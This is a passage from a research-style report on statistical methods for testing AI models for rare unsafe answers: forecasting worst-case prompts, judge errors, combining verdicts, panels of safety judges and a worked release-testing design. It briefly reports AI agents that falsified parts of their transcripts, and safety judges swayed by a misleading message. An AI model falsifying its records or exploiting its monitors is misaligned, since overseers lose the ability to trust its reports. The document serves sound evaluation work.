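Converting this back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) gives the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest 1 in a million. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 13.8, so moving from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% multiplies −ln p by about two-thirds. If the line is drawn through only these two points, for simplicity, the prediction is that −ln p for the riskiest prompt will be multiplied by two-thirds again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

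| Number of prompts | −ln p of the riskiest prompt | Its probability of unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

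The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts based on 1,000 prompts were more accurate than those based on 100.

Extrapolation also misses a rare group of prompts if the test included none of them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack that works half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such attack, and in that case its ten riskiest prompts can't be used to predict one. A million uses would include about 100 attacks, of which about 50 would succeed.

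This method cannot use a completely clean series, because every estimated probability is zero and the score for a probability of zero is minus infinity. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by calculating the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Importance sampling could also supply the missing probabilities.

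Angell and colleagues tried a related combination. They estimated the rates of 7,725 reworded requests by importance sampling, then used 30% of them to predict the highest rates among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The unseen set was little more than twice as large as the set used for prediction, and because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every original request must have had versions in both sets.

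### Wrong flags and different prompts

Both methods estimate how often the judge flags an answer, which is ps + (1 − p)f, so neither can be more accurate than the judge. When false alarms are more common than unsafe answers, the estimate mostly reflects the false alarms. More samples make the estimate more precise but do not correct this error.

With importance sampling, people can remove false alarms by reading the flagged answers, and correct for random misses by dividing the estimate by s. But a kind of failure that the judge never flags adds nothing to the estimate, even if the modified model produces it constantly. Angell and colleagues also used the judge's flags to choose the settings of their modified models, so failures the judge missed had no influence on that choice.

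In extreme-value forecasting, the judge's errors can change which prompts seem riskiest. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 makes a prompt with an unsafe rate of one in a million look about a thousand times as risky as it is. The ten prompts ranked riskiest may then be the ones the judge most often flags wrongly. A prompt whose failures the judge always misses won't appear among them. Checking for one specific sentence instead of using a judge removes the false alarms but misses every harmful answer that is worded differently.

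Checking a forecast after release doesn't necessarily reveal these errors. Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders on the replayed conversations and on real ones. If the graders miss a kind of misbehaviour in both, the forecast will look accurate.

An importance-sampling estimate applies to one exact prompt, and the rewordings described earlier showed that a small change to the prompt can make the estimate useless. The tester can reuse the modified model but has to make a new estimate for each wording.

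Extreme-value forecasting covers a whole population of prompts, but it assumes that the test prompts and the users' prompts come from the same population and may differ only in number. If users ask riskier questions than the testers did, the fitted line is wrong, and Jones and colleagues did not study how large the error might be.

The same limit applies to the simple bound of 3/n. Kaur points out that clean results on one set of prompts place no bound on another set unless the tester has reason to think the two are alike. In Kaur's comparison, prompts from two safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' questions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers to artificial prompts. Their estimates varied substantially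 with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

Replaying recent conversations reduces the problem. When Williams and colleagues kept the model and environment fixed and changed only the source of the conversations, from GPT-5.2's users to GPT-5.4's, the measured rates changed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. This is reassuring for ordinary use from one release to the next, but it is much weaker evidence about attackers, who can keep changing their prompts until one works.

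## How should runs be spread and their results combined?

A tester who treats any single flag as a failure gets the full benefit of repetition, but every false alarm also counts as a failure. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and errors are independent, 100 safe runs have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of raising at least one false alarm. Over the 427 runs of the earlier example, the chance for a perfectly safe prompt is 98.6%.

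Most flags are wrong when unsafe behaviour is rarer than false alarms. At this false-alarm rate, if one output in 10,000 is unsafe and s = 0.7, only 0.7% of flags are correct.

If false alarms on runs of the same prompt are correlated, they fall on fewer prompts, but their average number stays the same. Under the beta model with ρ = 0.7, a series of 100 safe runs of one prompt has only a 3% chance of containing a false alarm, but a series that contains any has about 34 on average. To a tester, such a series would look like a serious failure that recurs reliably.

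### Requiring more than one flag

Medical statisticians have studied rules that require at least k positive results out of n since the 1960s, according to the review by Fanshawe and colleagues. If each test is positive with probability q, independently, the chance of at least k positives is the sum, for j from k to n, of

C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. Setting q = s gives the rule's sensitivity, and setting q = f gives its false-alarm rate. Real programmes have used both extremes. In the COVID-19 antibody surveys that Böttcher and colleagues list, Vienna required three tests to be positive, while Santiago counted a person as positive if any of four tests was.

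The table compares several rules for combining repeated verdicts on one output, with s = 0.7 and f = 1%. The figures for three correlated verdicts assume the beta model.

| Rule | Sensitivity, independent | False alarms, independent | Sensitivity, ρ = 0.7 | False alarms, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 70% | 1% | 70% | 1% |
| Either of two | 91% | 1.99% | 76% | 1.30% |
| Both of two | 49% | 0.01% | 64% | 0.70% |
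| At least two of three | 78% | 0.03% | 70% | 0.95% |
| All three | 34% | 0.0001% | 60% | 0.58% |

If errors are independent, requiring two flags cuts false alarms a hundredfold, and a majority of three verdicts does better than a single verdict on both measures. If errors are correlated at ρ = 0.7, requiring two flags removes less than a third of the false alarms, and the majority vote performs almost exactly like a single verdict while using three times the resources. One benefit of correlation is that requiring a second flag discards fewer true flags.

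A tester can also apply a k-of-n rule to flags from fresh runs of one prompt, but this works badly when the unsafe behaviour is no more common than false alarms. In 427 runs, the prompt with an unsafe rate of 1% produces about seven flags on average, and a safe prompt produces about four. To keep the chance of failing a safe prompt below 5%, the tester has to require at least nine flags, and the unsafe prompt reaches nine only about 30% of the time. The rule works much better for frequent behaviour. With an unsafe rate of 20%, requiring at least two flags in 20 runs catches the prompt 82% of the time and fails a safe one 1.7% of the time.

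For rare behaviour it is therefore better to check each flagged output again than to wait for more flags. This adds few checks, because only flagged outputs need a second one. In the example with one unsafe output in 10,000, that means rechecking about 101 outputs instead of all 10,000. Böttcher and colleagues show that testing in series like this is as accurate as giving everyone both tests.

### Confirmation when mistakes repeat

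Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, works out how many positive results in a row make a diagnosis trustworthy. If errors are independent, the share of cases with n positives that are truly positive is

s^n × p / [s^n × p + f^n × (1 − p)].

Each flag multiplies the odds that the output is unsafe by s/f, which is 70 for this detector. With one unsafe output in 10,000, the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe is 0.7% after one flag, 33% after two and 97% after three.

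With ρ = 0.7, the share is 0.9% after two flags and 1.0% after three. The second and third verdicts mostly repeat the first, whether it was right or wrong. Balayla recognises this problem and recommends confirming a positive result with a different test where one exists.

Repeating the same test can provide only weak confirmation, as the Oxford stool-test data show. The first test was positive for 138 patients, of whom nine (6.5%) had cancer. Both tests were positive for 71, of whom eight (11%) had cancer. If the false alarms had been independent, about 11 patients without cancer would have tested positive twice, instead of 63, and roughly 40% of all patients who tested positive twice would have had cancer.

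A different second test can do far better. Pokharel and colleagues modelled 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, who took a rapid antigen test and then, if it was positive, a PCR test. Confirmation reduced false positives from 2,400 to 48 but raised missed infections from 6,000 to 7,400. If only 50 of the 100,000 were infected, the rapid test would produce about 3,000 false positives and 35 true ones, and confirmation would leave about 60 false and 32 true. These results assume that the two tests err independently, so they are close to the best that confirmation could achieve.

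The best rule may also treat detectors differently. Böttcher and colleagues combined three antigen tests, one of which had a median false-alarm rate of zero. One of the most efficient rules was to accept a positive from that test alone or from both of the others together. If the tests' errors are independent, their figures give this rule a sensitivity of 85% and almost no false alarms, compared with a sensitivity of 69% for the most precise test alone. An AI tester could similarly accept a flag from a precise detector alone but require two noisier detectors to agree.

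Whatever rule is used to combine results, people who read only the flagged outputs can't learn what the detector missed. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same problem in screening programmes where only people who test positive get the definitive examination, which biases estimates of the test's accuracy unless analysts correct for it. Reading a random sample of unflagged outputs reveals misses if they are fairly common, but if one output in 10,000 is unsafe, a sample of 300 will almost certainly contain none. The tester then needs outputs from a model that fails more often to measure the detector's sensitivity.

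### Panels of judges

Several different judges can vote on each output, but the evidence on safety judges suggests that voting helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave six open models items from six safety datasets and counted an item as flagged when at least four models flagged it. Individually, the models wrongly flagged 36.4% of harmless items on average. The panel wrongly flagged 21.6%, compared with the 8.6% expected if errors were independent, so it achieved about half of the predicted improvement. The models were fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters) and had very high false-alarm rates, so these figures may not apply to stronger judges.

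The panel flagged every harmless item when its members saw the same misleading message. Hu and Qu asked the models to judge each item again after reading a message that attributed the wrong label to six other reviewers. The average false-alarm rate rose to 87.5%. When the message said the other reviewers had abstained, the panel flagged 43.0% of harmless items. The models also changed verdicts to "unsafe" much more often (75% of the time) than to "safe" (17%). A judge that confirms flags should therefore not see the first judge's verdict, because it may simply agree.

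Adding judges can help even less when the judges are already accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested whether small models could recognise correct answers, the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time. This was 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge and took three times as many model calls. The top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for panels. It altered inputs in ways that should not affect the verdict and recorded the clear-cut items on which each of four safety judges changed its verdict. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdicts on less than 20% of the items where at least one did, which the study treats as approximate independence. But if each judge changes its verdict on 10% of items, this overlap would be only about 5% for independent judges, and an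 overlap of 20% would mean a correlation of about 0.26. The result also concerns unstable verdicts, but mistakes that judges make consistently are a more serious problem for screening.

### Changing the form of the check

Two detectors may share fewer mistakes if they have to reach their verdicts in different ways. The best direct evidence comes from software. A formal specification states in logic what a program should do. A language model can write one from a plain description, but it often gets the meaning wrong. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write each specification in two small formal languages, designed so that the same statement has a different structure in each. Their system accepts a specification only if another program proves that the two versions mean the same thing.

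Dai and colleagues measured how often two wrong specifications were wrong in the same way. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, the rate fell from 25.2% when both specifications used one standard language to 21.9% when they used the two new ones. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. These are relative reductions of 13% and 43%, so many shared mistakes remained. The researchers built both languages from the same initial attempts by the model, which probably preserved some of the model's misunderstandings.

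Real differences in structure seem to matter. When Dai and colleagues built two languages from separate attempts without requiring their structures to differ, the share of accepted specifications that were correct fell by 15%. This fits Kohli's finding that rewording the instructions hardly reduced the correlation between judges.

The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a vote among specifications in one language. It also accepted a specification for fewer tasks, 30% instead of 73% on HumanEval+ and 9% instead of 49% on LiveCodeBench. Much of that difference comes from accepting fewer incorrect specifications, since the model's initial attempts included a correct one for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

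There seems to be no comparable experiment on safety judges, and no program can prove that two judgments of harm are equivalent. For agents, the closest counterpart may be to compare a judge that reads the transcript with a program that checks what happened to files, accounts and network connections. A check of independent system logs would probably have caught the OpenAI agents that falsified parts of their transcripts in July 2026, even though the transcripts could have misled every judge that read them. For chat answers, where the text is the harm, a different kind of check is harder to find, and a person may be the best second detector.

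### Where to spend the next run

The ways of spending a testing budget reduce different correlations, and none reduces them all.

| Extra spending | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another verdict on the same output | Random changes in the detector's verdict | Mistakes it repeats on that output, and runs that happened to be safe |
| Another run of the same prompt | Runs that happened to be safe, and mistakes tied to one output | Whatever is common to all answers to that prompt |
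| A new prompt | Dependence on the unsafe rate and typical answers of one prompt | Detector blind spots and test conditions common to all prompts |
| Another date | Temporary faults and changes in the service | Prompts that never trigger the behaviour, and detector blind spots |
| A different kind of detector | Mistakes peculiar to the first detector | Mistakes that both make |
| People reading flagged and unflagged outputs | False alarms, and common misses | Rare misses outside the sample, and behaviour that no run produced |

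To estimate an average, it is usually best to use new prompts rather than repeat old ones. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) consider a fixed number of runs divided equally among prompts. With n runs per prompt, a correlation of ρ between runs of the same prompt inflates the variance of the average by the same factor as before, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so each prompt should get one run. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on two sets of mathematics questions and found correlations of 0.44 and 0.48 in whether the model repeated its usual answer. At those correlations, even unlimited runs of one question are equivalent to only a little over two independent runs.

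Rerunning makes sense when each new prompt is expensive to prepare. If preparing a prompt costs c_p and running it costs c_r, the best number of runs per prompt is about

√[(c_p / c_r) × (1 − ρ) / ρ].

If setting up a task in an agent test costs the same as 20 runs, this gives 13 runs per task at ρ = 0.1 and four or five at ρ = 0.5.

In *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) checked this principle by spending nearly the same number of tokens in three ways. They compared two strategies for agents that search the web and answer a question from the results. A "reading" in the table is a new answer generated from the same search results.

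| Questions | Search runs per question | Readings per search run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Using more questions reduced the standard error by 33% compared with five readings, and by 12.6% compared with three search runs. But it required more than twice as many search requests as the design with five readings. It was not clear which of those two designs was better when they were compared by money spent instead of tokens used.

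Ning and colleagues also tested whether more consistent answers would give a more precise comparison. Setting the temperature to zero cut disagreement between repeated readings from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error hardly changed because most of the uncertainty came from other sources.

Adding prompts does not reduce error that comes from the judge. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing projected that using fewer test items and more judges would reduce the standard error by 9% at the same cost. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test that needs no judge, adding questions was the best first step. Running each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design based on a small pilot study.

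Once every prompt has been run, the tester can use any remaining runs to repeat prompts, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) also recommends. Repeating prompts is useful before then if the tester wants to know how much unsafe rates differ between prompts, which a single run of each can't show. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates this variation to predict how often attackers will succeed with many attempts. Among the options it tried with a total of about 8,000 runs, ten runs on each of about 800 prompts worked best.

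A tester can also use early results to choose which prompts to rerun, but this may leave other prompts untested for a long time. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), an adaptive method had tried only 26% of the prompts in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, after enough runs to try every prompt once. After three times as many runs, it had tried 76%. Running every prompt once before adapting avoids this problem.

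Spreading runs over several dates is worthwhile if the service may change. If a fault affects one day in ten, 10,000 runs on one random day have a 10% chance of coinciding with it. Making 1,000 runs on each of ten randomly chosen days raises the chance to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the fault causes unsafe behaviour in 5% of runs, a detector with sensitivity s = 0.7 should produce about 35 true flags from 1,000 runs on an affected day.

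### A design from pilot to report

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new chat model gives unsafe answers to fewer than one in 1,000 of its users' prompts, and can do at most 10,000 runs. The figures in this example are invented, but the calculations would be the same for real ones.

The pilot uses an older model that fails in about 10% of runs, because developers can learn little about how failures cluster from a model that almost never fails. The developer runs 200 prompts five times each, and people label all 1,000 answers. Two runs per prompt would take less work but might give a misleading estimate of the clustering. When Ning and colleagues increased the number of search runs from two to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to differences between questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%.

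Suppose 100 answers are unsafe, and two runs of the same prompt receive different labels 9% of the time. The formula used earlier for pairs of verdicts gives a correlation between runs of

ρ = 1 − 0.09 / (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

The developer also tries two detectors of different kinds. Each flags 70 of the 100 unsafe answers, and 83 are flagged by at least one of them. Each also flags nine of the 900 safe answers. The unsafe answers come from a limited number of prompts, so the 83% figure is uncertain, and a cautious developer might plan with a sensitivity of 0.7 for the pair. Even this could be too high if the new model fails in ways that are harder to recognise.

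Under the beta model with ρ = 0.5, when failures are rare, the second run of a prompt adds half as much to the chance of finding a failure as the first, the third adds a third as much, and so on. Ten runs of one prompt therefore add as much as running about 2.9 different prompts once each (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10). If 10,000 runs are all clean and the detector is perfect, the 95% upper bound on the average unsafe rate is 0.03% with 10,000 prompts but 0.10% with 1,000 prompts run ten times each. The developer therefore samples 10,000 prompts from recent conversations and runs each once.

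When an agent task takes as many resources to set up as 20 runs, the same reasoning favours about ten runs per task for detection, compared with the four or five that are best for estimating an average. Using five runs per task would lose only about 6% of the value for detection.

A person reads every answer that either detector flags. This keeps sensitivity high, and the person removes the false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per detector, there will be at most about 200 false alarms, which take a little over three hours to read at one a minute. The developer mixes in 200 randomly chosen unflagged answers and hides which are which, so that the detectors don't influence the reader. If all 200 unflagged answers in the sample are safe, the rate of unsafe answers among all unflagged ones is probably below 1.5%. This check would expose a detector that misses something common, but the sample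 is far too small to show that the rate is as low as one in 1,000.

The developer would like to stop early if the results are good. An ordinary 95% bound doesn't allow this, because checking it after every batch gives chance many opportunities to produce a favourable result. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe describe a test that stays valid however often the tester looks. Adapted to this example, it starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

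1 + λ(r − u).

Here u is 1 if the person confirms an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. The rate r is 0.0007, the expected rate of confirmed unsafe answers if one answer in 1,000 is unsafe and s = 0.7. The developer chooses λ in advance. If the true rate is r or higher, the average multiplier is at most 1, and the score has no more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the score reaches 20, the developer can stop and conclude that the true rate is below r.

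With λ = 0.8, every clean prompt raises the score by 0.056% and every confirmed unsafe answer cuts it by about 80%. The developer can stop after about 5,350 prompts if all are clean. Each confirmed unsafe answer adds about 2,870 clean prompts to that total, so the budget allows for only one. A fixed test of 10,000 prompts would allow for two, but the developer could not stop early.

The score has to be updated once per prompt, not once per run. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe found that, on the harder mathematics questions in their study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its usual answer less than half the time on average. When they applied a stopping rule to repeated runs of single questions, it still indicated for 24% of the questions that the model favoured one answer. This may have been true of those questions, but not of the average. When they applied the rule across questions, it never indicated this.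 The rule also assumes that prompts are independent draws from the population of interest, which 10,000 variations on a few templates would not be.

After confirming an unsafe answer, the developer should rerun that prompt to find out whether the model fails every time or only occasionally. These reruns help with the repair but do not count towards the score. The developer should also decide beforehand which behaviours would block the release after a single confirmed case, since an average failure rate below one in 1,000 is not reassuring if the one failure is catastrophic. After a repair, the new version needs a new score and new prompts.

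If the person confirms one unsafe answer, the developer could stop after about 8,220 prompts and report that the average unsafe rate is below one in 1,000. Readers can judge that claim only if the report gives the source of the prompts, the number of runs of each, the dates and software version, and the stopping rule. The report should also say that the sensitivity of 0.7 comes from an older model's answers, and show how the result changes if the true sensitivity is lower. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the same data would support only a limit of one in 714. Publishing the labels for each prompt, including those from the pilot, would let others check ρ and count the unsafe answers that both detectors missed.
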